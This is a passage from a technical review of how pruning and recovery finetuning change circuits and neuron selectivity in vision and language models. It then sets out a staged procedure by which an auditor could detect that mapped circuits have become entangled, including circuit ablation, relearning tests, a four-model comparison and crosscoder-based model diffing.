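| Dense, finetuned on labels | 0.782 | 0.884 |
| 70% sparse, Wanda | 0.766 | 0.880 |
| 90% sparse, Wanda | 0.702 | 0.857 |

If pruning had spread the information across more neurons, probes would need more neurons to perform as well as before. At 70% sparsity, probes on eight neurons still performed about as well, and the later blocks did not change. At 90%, the early blocks lost some information. This weakens the explanation, but the network may still use more neurons after pruning, because probes measure what can be read from neurons rather than what the network uses.

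Another explanation is that pruned models are more fragile. Extracting a circuit means replacing thousands of nodes with their average values, so if a model tolerates this badly, its circuit must keep more nodes. In DeiT-B, replacing a random 10% of nodes left the dense model with 58% of its accuracy, the 70% sparse model with 35% and the 90% sparse model with 7%. When Zhang replaced nodes with their values on other images instead of their averages, the growth in circuit size nearly disappeared at 90% sparsity but remained at 70%. Fragility may explain much of the growth at 90%, but it cannot explain all of it at 70%, because the Wanda and magnitude models tolerated ablation equally well and their circuits still differed in size.

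### Neurons that finetuning changed more than pruning

For each class, Zhang took the 50 neurons in the last block that most affected the class's score and measured how well each one separated that class from the rest. This measure, called discriminability, is the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to a random image of the class than to a random image of another class. For neurons whose activity counts against the class, Zhang reversed the comparison. Label entropy measures how widely a neuron responds across classes, so a higher value suggests a more polysemantic neuron.

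| Model | Discriminability | Label entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.853 | 3.23 |
| Dense, finetuned on labels | 0.773 | 3.40 |
| 70% sparse, finetuned on labels | 0.791 | 3.39 |
| 70% sparse, distilled | 0.818 | 3.55 |
| 90% sparse, distilled | 0.739 | 3.86 |

With the same finetuning, the pruned model's neurons were slightly more selective than those of the unpruned control. Comparing only the first and third rows would wrongly suggest that pruning made neurons less selective. Finetuning the dense model at a tenth of the learning rate still lowered its discriminability to 0.798. In DeiT-B, finetuning again had a larger effect than pruning, but pruning lowered discriminability further instead of raising it, so the direction of pruning's effect depends on the model.

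The control for the distilled models is the dense model, so the fall from 0.853 to 0.818 and the rise in entropy with sparsity cannot come from finetuning on labels. This is the best sign in Zhang's data that pruning and recovery together can make neurons respond more widely. The answer also depends on the recovery method. Distillation kept the outputs closer to the dense model's than label finetuning did, yet the neurons responded to a broader range of classes.

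### Putting back the weights of one circuit

Zhang's restoration test uses pruned models without finetuning. Pruning DeiT-III to 70% with Wanda reduced average accuracy on the 100 classes to 70%. For one class at a time, Zhang then restored the original values of the pruned weights that belonged to that class's circuit in the dense model. These made up 3.6% of the weights in the blocks, on average. Accuracy on the class rose to 84%, and the restoration reversed 93% of the drop in the log-probability the model gave to the correct class.

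Restoring weights inside other classes' circuits undid at most 42% of the damage, and restoring weights inside random sets of nodes undid at most 22%. Zhang also restored weights from outside the class's own circuit that had similar pruning scores and were in the same layers. When exactly equal numbers of weights were restored, those inside the class's own circuit undid 94% of the damage and those outside it undid 8%. Restoring the class's own circuit worked better in all 100 classes.

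This is strong evidence that the dense circuits contain weights the model needs for each class. It also shows that one-shot pruning leaves the dense model's arrangement largely usable, since restoring a small set of old weights makes the model work again without any training. The 42% for other classes' circuits suggests that the classes share many of these weights, although part of the benefit comes from restoring weights anywhere in the same layers.

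The test does not show that recovery finetuning works the same way, because Zhang's fixed mask kept exactly these weights at zero, so finetuning had to repair the class by adjusting the remaining weights. Zhang did not test finetuning with the mask released.

### The pruned model before recovery

Zhang's control isolates the effect of finetuning an intact model. But the view that finetuning rebuilds mixing is about pruned models, in which surviving neurons take over lost functions. An intact model has no lost functions, so this kind of mixing would not appear in the control. The 0.58 points attributed to pruning would include it, along with any change already present before finetuning.

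Splitting that figure between pruning and finetuning would require circuits from the pruned model before finetuning, and Zhang extracted none. An appendix lists the models that had only been pruned under the restoration test and an analysis of which classes lose accuracy, both of which use circuits from the dense model. The study therefore cannot show how much mixing survived pruning and how much finetuning rebuilt. It does limit how much either step could have changed the overall amount of sharing at 70% sparsity, unless the two had large, opposite effects. If pruning had removed a lot of sharing, finetuning would have had to restore almost exactly the same amount.

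### Image studies without the control

Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned the image classifier GoogLeNet in several ways and retrained it, sometimes for 50 epochs or more. They used an automated interpretability score, which is high for a unit if the images that strongly activate it are similar enough to predict which new image will activate it. They found no significant relationship between this score and the share of weights pruned (correlation 0.092).

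They retrained an unpruned GoogLeNet for 50 more epochs, but only to check whether extra training explained the high accuracy of some pruned models. It reached 72.1%, just below the best pruned model's 72.3%. They did not report its interpretability score, so their results don't rule out that retraining shifted the scores of all the models together. This problem affects their main conclusion less than it would affect a comparison with the original model, because models that were retrained alike differ only in how much they were pruned.

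The score itself is a bigger concern. Pruned networks without finetuning also scored highly, even when their accuracy was about 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Von Rad and Seuffert point out that a network whose units respond only to colours would be easy to predict and almost useless. They found that pruning did not reliably raise or lower the score. Because the score hardly changes when a network loses nearly all function, it is unlikely to detect two functions merging.

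In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) drew a bolder conclusion, attributing changes in a ResNet-18's saliency maps to pruning. These maps mark the pixels that most influence a prediction. In their network, trained on ten classes, light to moderate pruning made the maps more concentrated and, by their tests, more accurate about which pixels mattered.

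They describe their procedure as finetuning, but they reset the surviving weights to their initial values and trained the network again. The right control, which they don't report, would be a dense network reset and retrained in the same way. It would show how much the maps vary between training runs. Accuracy went from 84.2% without pruning to 83.1% at 10% sparsity and 85.6% at 30%, with no steady trend, which suggests that this variation may not be small.

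In Zhang's models, finetuning alone produced a similar improvement. One standard test reveals an image's pixels in the map's order of importance and gives a higher score if the model's confidence rises early. The score rose from 0.599 in the dense model to 0.708 in the finetuned control, and was 0.662 at 70% sparsity. Label finetuning had increased the model's overall confidence, and most of the rise disappeared when Zhang divided the score by that confidence, so the maps themselves had hardly improved. Suwal and colleagues used different tests and a different kind of retraining, so the same explanation may not apply to their maps, but they did not rule it out.

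Their other finding is closer to the question of entanglement. They studied the parachute class with CRAFT, which groups the network's activations on pieces of an image into ten "concepts". In the unpruned network, the most important concept was brightly coloured canopies against blue sky. From 30% sparsity onwards, concepts increasingly mixed parachutes with water, fabric or text, and at 70% only the top one was still mostly about parachutes. At 70% sparsity, accuracy was 84.0%, almost the same as before pruning.

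The observation that concepts can look very different at equal accuracy holds without a control. The claim that heavy pruning forced separate features together is not yet established, because it rests on a visual comparison of one class, and Suwal and colleagues do not show how much the concepts would differ between two unpruned networks. Zhang found little change in sharing at the same sparsity, although in a much larger model that kept its trained weights.

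### Controlled comparisons in language models

No comparable study of a language model seems to exist. *INTERLACE* (2025) finetuned an unpruned control when testing a method for removing layers from models that handle images and text, but it compared the models only on task performance. Finetuning may disturb dense language models less than it disturbed Zhang's image classifiers. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), recent work suggests that current finetuning methods mostly make shallow edits to a language model's existing circuitry.

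There is more evidence on language models that have been pruned but not yet finetuned. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on dense and pruned versions of three small models and counted the features they could match between the two. In a Llama model pruned to 50% sparsity, 71% of the dense model's features had a match after Wanda pruning and 51% after magnitude pruning. Rare features survived much better than common ones, and the researchers suggest that pruning preserves specialised information while destroying generic features.

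Matching features between the dense and pruned models may exaggerate how many survived pruning. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting values shared fewer than 4% of their features. Borobia and colleagues use this as a baseline and treat the much higher match rates between dense and pruned models as real. But their reference autoencoders for the two models used the same seed, so they may have started from identical values. Rarely active features receive few updates in training, so they would stay close to those values and match regardless of what pruning did. That could also explain why rare features seemed to survive best. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) avoids the matching problem by applying one fixed autoencoder to both versions of a model. However, it mainly studies quantization, which stores weights less precisely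 instead of removing them, and it describes the area as sparsely explored.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, examined a circuit in GPT-2 that other researchers had already mapped. The circuit's 26 attention heads help the model complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a drink to" with "Mary". The most important heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Faumi and Sumanathilaka pruned whole heads or whole neurons and did not retrain the model.

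| Pruned, by weight size | Correct name preferred | Contribution of the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | +3.58 |
| 50% of heads | 45.7% | 0 |
| 30% of neurons | 17.7% | −1.10 |

Removing heads deleted the name movers. Removing neurons left all 26 heads in place but made the name movers attend to the wrong person, so the model preferred "John". Faumi and Sumanathilaka blame the loss of the largest neurons, which is puzzling because their stated method removes the neurons with the smallest weights. Whatever the cause, only the heads' inputs were wrong. Finetuning could correct those inputs and restore the old circuit, or it could train other heads to do the job. The researchers say they did not study finetuning after pruning.

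They also tested a second GPT-2 circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. One attention head, number 7 in layer 10, belongs to both circuits. In the first task it suppresses the correct name more strongly than any other head, and in the second it compares the years. The dense model therefore already has a part that serves two unrelated functions. Faumi and Sumanathilaka analysed the circuits separately and did not ask whether pruning changed this sharing. A small first test in a language model would be to finetune their pruned models and an unpruned copy, and to ablate this head on both tasks at each stage.

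## How an auditor could tell that an interpretable structure has degraded

Suppose a developer prunes a code model, and an auditor maps its circuits for closing quotes and closing brackets and finds that they share no nodes. The developer then finetunes the model to recover accuracy. To check whether the two functions are still separate, the auditor can combine several existing tests. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort, because their results can show which of the more demanding ones are worth running.

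### Comparing the zeros

The auditor compares the weights from before and after finetuning and counts those that were zero and no longer are. If the developer kept the pruning mask fixed, the count is zero. This check takes minutes and needs no test data, but the auditor needs both sets of weights. If the developer used LoRA, the auditor also needs the LoRA matrices and has to add their product to the main weights before counting.

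If some pruned weights have become nonzero again, the auditor can set them back to zero and rerun the quote and bracket tasks. If accuracy doesn't change, the restored connections probably contribute little to either task. If it falls, part of the computation now runs through connections missing from the old map.

This test misses any mixing that runs through the surviving connections, so an unchanged zero pattern is not enough to pass the model.

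### Rerunning the old circuit

Next, the auditor ablates every node in the finetuned model except those on the old list for closing quotes, and checks whether the circuit still works. The average values that replace the ablated nodes should come from the finetuned model, because finetuning may have shifted them. The auditor should compare the circuit's answers with the finetuned model's answers rather than the correct ones, since finetuning may have changed some of the model's answers.

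An auditor needs a baseline to interpret the score. In Zhang's image classifiers, trained circuits agreed with their models on about 90% of test images, but random circuits of the same size agreed on up to 68%. An old circuit that scored 70% on such a test would be little better than a random one.

To test necessity, the auditor ablates only the circuit's nodes in the full model. To test for entanglement, the auditor needs to measure both functions each time. In this table of invented results, the model chooses between two continuations, so guessing gives 50%.

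| Nodes ablated | Quotes, before finetuning | Brackets, before | Quotes, after | Brackets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Quote circuit | 52% | 94% | 53% | 71% |
| Bracket circuit | 95% | 51% | 97% | 52% |

After finetuning, ablating the quote circuit also hurts performance on brackets, so brackets have come to depend on some of that circuit's nodes, but quotes have not come to depend on the bracket circuit. An auditor who measured only quotes would have seen two nearly identical columns and missed the change.

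The auditor should also test the circuit on inputs unlike those used to find it, such as strings that contain an apostrophe or are hundreds of characters long. If the circuit handled these inputs before finetuning and now fails on them while the full model succeeds, the model now handles them differently. If the circuit failed on them from the start, the original map was inaccurate, and finetuning didn't cause the failure.

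Rerunning old circuits requires test examples and the ability to edit activations while the model runs. It can miss nodes outside both old circuits that now serve both functions, and it can miss sharing when other parts of the model compensate for the ablated ones. If the old circuit fails, an auditor can't tell from this test whether the function has become mixed with another or has only moved.

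### Extracting a fresh circuit

The auditor can then search the finetuned model for new circuits and make three comparisons. A change in circuit size shows whether there is more to interpret. Low overlap with the old circuit suggests that the earlier description of the circuit is out of date. Only the number of nodes that the quote and bracket circuits share is direct evidence about entanglement.

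Extraction settings can affect sharing more than finetuning does. The size of the core that Zhang's class circuits shared varied with the settings:

| How Zhang extracted the circuits | Shared core, dense model | Shared core, 90% pruned and recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 2.66% | 3.11% |
| Training images sorted by class | 1.09% | 3.54% |
| Circuits had to classify all 1,000 classes | 11.9% | 25.0% |

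Pruning and recovery seem to triple the shared core with sorted images, but they raise it by about a sixth under the standard method. The circuits in the last row share much more because they contain everything the model needs to recognise other classes. They also differ from the standard circuits in a few other settings. An auditor should therefore choose the settings before seeing any results and use them for every model.

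Differences in circuit size between models are more reliable than the sizes themselves. On six classes, a second shuffled order changed the gap between Zhang's distilled 90% sparse model and the dense model only from 2.1 to 2.3 points. But when Zhang trained smaller circuits directly instead of trimming larger ones, the dense model's circuits reached the same fidelity with 7.3 points fewer nodes. A figure such as "15% of the nodes" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method that produced it.

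Even identical extraction runs disagreed on about 3% of Zhang's nodes, because GPU calculations are not exactly repeatable. Repeating the extraction and combining the results should help. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition between circuit-finding methods, concludes that combining methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. In an audit, however, filtering could remove a node that has only begun to take on a second function, because its effect may be weak and unstable.

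Extracting the circuits again requires full access to the weights, many examples of each function and much more compute than the earlier tests. It can also return a circuit that the model doesn't use, so the auditor should repeat the ablation and unusual-input tests on the new circuits.

### Training briefly on a function that should be gone

Developers may claim that pruning completely removed a function. An auditor cannot check this with a circuit search if the function no longer works, but can train a copy of the pruned model on examples of the function and count the training steps until it works again.

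The auditor has to compare the count with that of a fresh network that has the same size and mask and has learned everything except this function. A network with random weights would be a poor baseline because it would also have to learn the basics of the task. The difference can be large, as in Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment, where suppressed knowledge came back in a seventh of the steps.

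An auditor can run the test on the pruned model before and after recovery finetuning to see whether finetuning brought some of the function back. If relearning the function took 300 steps before finetuning and 60 after, finetuning probably rebuilt parts that the function can use, even if the finetuning data contained no examples of it.

Results from one model may not apply to another. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, the return of the unwanted parity task depended heavily on the random seed of the original training. The test also doesn't show where in the model the remains of the function are. Ablation after relearning can show which nodes the function now uses, but the extra training may have moved it there. The auditor needs examples of the function, which may be hard to obtain if the function is dangerous, and permission to train a copy of the model.

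### Comparing four models

The tests above can show that sharing increased during finetuning, but finetuning might have had the same effect on an unpruned model. To separate the effects, the auditor needs the dense and pruned models, each before and after the same finetuning. The dense model after finetuning is the finetuned dense control. If D₁ and D₂ are a measurement on the dense model before and after finetuning, and P₁ and P₂ are the same measurement on the pruned model, then

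excess = (P₂ − P₁) − (D₂ − D₁)

This is finetuning's effect on the pruned model minus its effect on the dense one. The following numbers are invented:

| Share of nodes in an average circuit | Before finetuning | After finetuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 15.0% | 15.2% | +0.2 points |
| Pruned model | 9.0% | 13.5% | +4.5 points |

The excess is 4.5 − 0.2 = 4.3 points. Pruning had reduced the circuits by 15.0 − 9.0 = 6.0 points, so the excess is 72% of what pruning removed. An auditor who compared only the first and last models would see the circuits shrink from 15.0% to 13.5% and miss most of the change during finetuning.

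A damaged model may have small circuits because it computes less, so the 72% figure doesn't measure how much entanglement came back. For example, a pruned model might close every string with a double quote. One or two nodes are enough to reproduce that behaviour perfectly, so comparing circuits at matched fidelity doesn't correct for the lost computation. When finetuning restores the ability to distinguish the two kinds of quote, the circuit has to grow, even if it shares nothing with the circuit for brackets.

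An auditor can reduce this problem by testing only functions and inputs that the pruned model still handles correctly, or by asking for a less heavily pruned version. The formula can also use the share of each circuit's nodes that other circuits contain, which doesn't have to rise when a function is repaired. The auditor can also compare circuit size with accuracy across checkpoints saved during recovery. If circuits grow only while accuracy is rising, repair is a likely explanation, but growth that continues after accuracy levels off needs a different explanation.

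The formula also assumes that finetuning would have affected both models equally if pruning had not changed their internal arrangement. But a model damaged by pruning makes larger errors, so the same training may change its weights more. The excess therefore includes every effect of finetuning that depends on pruning, whether or not it involves mixing.

Measurement error matters more here than in a simple comparison. If each of the four averages has an independent standard error of 0.3 points, the excess has a standard error of 0.6 points. An excess of 4.3 points would be easy to distinguish from measurement error, but an excess of 0.6 points, about the size of the increase Zhang attributed to pruning, would not. Measuring the same functions in all four models reduces the error, because some functions have large circuits in every model.

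### How finetuning changes circuits in unpruned models

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compared circuits in language models before and after ordinary finetuning, without pruning. Most of the added and deleted edges were in the middle layers, the added nodes were mainly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed. An auditor with little compute could therefore start with the middle layers.

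The study kept edges that scored above the 95th percentile, so its circuits always contained about the top 5% of edges. This can exaggerate change, because an edge whose own effect stays the same will drop out of the circuit if enough other edges become stronger. An auditor who uses such a cutoff should compare the edges' scores as well as which edges are in the circuit.

Changes from finetuning seem difficult to predict from the old model. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) finetuned the language model Mistral-7B and compared the 50 highest-ranked parts of its circuits with those that different methods had selected before finetuning. Methods that relied on the model's state before finetuning did not predict the shift. The paper's own method, which is designed to predict where finetuning will lead, came closest.

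Neither study was about pruned models. Their results are useful for the D₂ − D₁ part of the formula, but they don't show how finetuning changes circuits that pruning has damaged.

### Relocation, thresholds and repeated runs

A function can move to other nodes without mixing with anything. The old circuit then fails and its overlap with the fresh one is low, which looks like serious damage. But if the fresh circuits are no larger, share no more nodes and still pass the ablation test, the auditor only needs a new map. Combining the tests separates the main cases:

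| Old quote circuit | Ablating the fresh quote circuit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still works | Damages only quotes | No important change |
| Fails | Damages only quotes | Quotes moved |
| Still works | Damages quotes and brackets | Brackets now use some quote nodes |
| Fails | Damages quotes and brackets | Quotes moved and now share nodes with brackets |

The last two explanations assume that the same ablation damaged only quotes before finetuning.

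There is no accepted threshold for how much sharing is too much. An auditor could set a statistical threshold by finetuning the dense model 19 times, with the data in a different order each time, and measuring the change in sharing after each run. The auditor would then flag a pair of functions if its sharing changed more in the pruned model than in any of the 19 runs. If pruning made no difference, this would happen only 5% of the time. An auditor who tested 100 pairs would therefore expect about five false alarms, so flagged pairs need a second test with new examples.

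A practical threshold depends on how people will use the map. If an operator plans to switch off one function in an emergency, an auditor could set the limit at two percentage points of damage to any other important function. A small but statistically clear increase in sharing might be harmless by this standard.

An auditor judging one finished model has to repeat the extraction but not the finetuning. Researchers who want to learn whether a recovery method tends to cause mixing have to repeat both. Zhang's intervals come from resampling image classes, not from repeating either step, so they leave out some of the variation between runs.

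### Testing the audit on planted circuits

An auditor can check how often these tests are wrong by using models whose circuits are already known. Tracr, for example, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its user knows which part of the network carries out each step. But its networks are unlike trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and no features overlap.

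Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues built a more realistic set of 86 small transformers, which they describe in *InterpBench* (2024). For most of them, they started with a Tracr program and assigned each step to an attention head or a feedforward layer in a new network. They then trained the network with interchange interventions, which work as follows:

1. Run the program and the network on one input.
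2. Replace the value of one step with its value on a second input, and do the same to the part of the network assigned to that step.
3. Penalise the network if its output differs from the program's.

Parts of the network with no assigned step never undergo a replacement, so they can still do some of the computation undetected. Gupta and colleagues addressed this with "strict" training, which also replaces the values of unassigned parts and penalises any change in the output. They trained their 16 main models until both tests reached 100% on held-out inputs. Training usually took one to eight hours on one graphics processor. Unassigned parts can still contribute a value that is the same for every input.

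In a test of how well circuit-finding methods recovered the planted circuits, ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and keeps those that matter, clearly did better than a learned mask over nodes. But in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, learned masks and methods that use gradients to estimate each part's effect did better than the other approaches. The best method may therefore depend on the models and the scoring, so an auditor shouldn't rely on one benchmark to choose it.

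Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, extended the set and tested more methods on 16 held-out cases. Their two new methods had median AUROCs of about 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it. A method with such a score can still return mostly wrong edges. For example, if 20 of 1,000 edges belong to the circuit, and a method finds 90% of them but also includes 10% of the rest, it returns 18 correct edges and 98 wrong ones.

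Tan and colleagues also tried to plant circuits from 30 more programs and kept only the 8 models that passed their check, so strict training doesn't always succeed.

For an audit of entanglement, the main limitation is that each InterpBench model performs only one task. The auditor would need models with two planted functions. Strict training suggests a way to make them:

- Plant separate circuits for quotes and brackets, then continue training towards a program in which both use the same node. The audit should detect the change.
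- Continue training another copy towards the original program. Any alarm is false.
- In a third copy, move the quote function to a different node without sharing. The audit should report relocation but not mixing.

Repeating this with many small models would give the rates of missed mixing and false alarms. These rates would be only a rough guide for large models, for which there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit.

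### Model diffing

The tests so far require the auditor to choose which functions to examine. Model diffing compares a model's features before and after finetuning without requiring that choice, so it can reveal changes the auditor didn't think to look for.

A common tool for this is the crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It describes the activations of both models with one list of features. Each feature has one strength for a given input but two directions, one for each model. If d₁ and d₂ are a feature's directions in the old and new models, its relative norm is

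½ × [1 + (‖d₂‖ − ‖d₁‖) ÷ max(‖d₁‖, ‖d₂‖)]

A value of 0 means the feature appears only in the old model, 1 means only in the new one, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both.

Values near 1 can be misleading. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025) compared a two-billion-weight language model before and after chatbot training. A standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as new, but most were also present in the old model. The crosscoder's training penalty had shrunk some features' old directions to zero because those features were weaker in the old model. In other cases, the crosscoder had represented the old version of a feature as a combination of other features. Replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the most active features largely solved both problems.

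The crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs, and an auditor of entanglement needs to make a similar distinction. It also fails to reproduce part of the activations. Over whole responses, that part contained at least as much information about the chatbot's behaviour as the part it reproduced.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues developed a more sensitive crosscoder, described in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026). It reserves some features for differences between the two models and trains them to predict those differences. The researchers tested it on ten language models finetuned to have one unusual trait, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. In all ten, it found a feature they could use to strengthen or weaken the trait. Older crosscoders succeeded in four to six of the models.

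Kassem and colleagues also checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of a model. All the features reserved for differences had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, on a slightly different scale where 0.5 also means equally strong in both copies. An auditor could run the same check before trusting any difference.

These successes may not carry over to recovery finetuning. *Diff Mining* (2026) repeats an argument that models finetuned for one narrow purpose are unrealistically easy to detect. Recovery finetuning usually has no single theme, so its effects should be harder to find. Choosing between methods is also difficult. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers tested two leading methods on different kinds of model and scored them in different ways, so the results can't be compared.

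Crosscoders could detect merging more directly. For example, they could show that the features for quotes and brackets have directions at right angles in the pruned model but almost the same direction after finetuning. Both crosscoder studies looked for new features instead of pairs that had moved together, so this use still needs testing. An auditor would also need ablation to confirm even a clear result, because a crosscoder describes activations and doesn't show which later parts of the model use them.

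### Cost and access

Auditing everything a large model does would take a lot of compute. With 100 functions, four models and five repeated extractions, the auditor would need 2,000 circuits. Delta-Crosscoder used about 200 million tokens of text to compare a single layer of two models. To use less compute, the auditor could run the least demanding tests on every function and extract fresh circuits only for those that fail. Tan and colleagues also suggest training one network on many known circuits and using it to predict circuits in new models, but so far they have tried this only on small models with planted circuits.

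The checkpoints that the developer hands over determine which questions the auditor can answer:

| Checkpoints | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| Final model only | How much sharing there is now |
| Dense and final models | The combined effect of pruning and finetuning |
| Pruned and final models | What changed during finetuning, but not whether pruning was the reason |
| Dense, pruned and final models, and a finetuned dense control | The excess |

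Developers may not keep the pruned model from before finetuning, since its accuracy is poor and they don't intend to use it. If they pruned in one step and kept the mask fixed, the auditor can usually recreate that model by taking the dense model and zeroing the weights that are zero in the final model. This doesn't work if they pruned gradually or adjusted the remaining weights during pruning.

The finetuned dense control usually won't exist, so someone has to train it. Training it requires the recovery data, the learning rate, the number of steps and preferably the order of the examples. If the pruned model was finetuned by distillation from the original dense model, that dense model can serve as the control. An auditor who can only send text to the model and read its answers can't run any of the tests in this sequence.

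### Preventing the damage

Developers can take several steps to protect a readable structure, but the evidence for them is uneven.

Keeping the pruning mask fixed during finetuning certainly prevents new connections, and an auditor can verify that it stayed fixed by comparing which weights are zero before and after. There is no direct evidence that a fixed mask also keeps functions separate. Zhang's study has no models finetuned without the mask for comparison.

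The evidence on keeping a sparsity penalty on during recovery is indirect. *On the creation of narrow AI* applied its group lasso penalty before pruning, and that training erased one parity task instead of separating two working ones. The penalty may also make recovery harder. When the researchers reduced a network to recognising even digits, pruning quickly and then recovering without the penalty often worked best. In their language model, the penalty made pruning less harmful but slightly worsened predictions, and ordinary pruning followed by recovery training seemed more efficient. They did not measure whether functions separated in either network.

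Zhang provides good evidence that distilling a pruned model, instead of training it on labels, keeps its outputs closer to the original's. At 70% sparsity, the KL divergence between the pruned and dense models' predictions was 0.15 after distillation and 0.72 after training on labels. Much of that gap came from higher confidence, and correcting for it reduced the second figure to 0.29. The evidence that distillation better preserves internal structure is weaker. Circuits were 0.57 points larger than the dense model's after distillation and 0.75 points larger after training on labels, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Neurons also became less selective after distillation, so distillation may hide internal changes by keeping the outputs close to the original's.

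Strict interchange training could be adapted to keep the quote circuit in place during recovery, by penalising the model whenever nodes outside the circuit affect its choice of quote mark. InterpBench shows that small networks can learn to follow a chosen circuit, but Gupta and colleagues used the method to build test models, not to protect existing ones. It would also work only for functions that the auditor has already mapped correctly.

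Repeating the audit after every update limits how long an outdated circuit map stays in use, though it doesn't prevent damage. The evidence that circuits change during finetuning, and that the old model is a poor guide to those changes, is a strong reason to do this. For small updates, the auditor could compare which weights are zero and rerun the old circuits, then extract new circuits only if a result exceeds the chosen threshold. The thresholds should always measure change from the first audited version. If they measured change from the previous version, and each update could add two points of damage to the bracket task when the quote circuit is switched off, ten updates could add twenty points without triggering an alarm.
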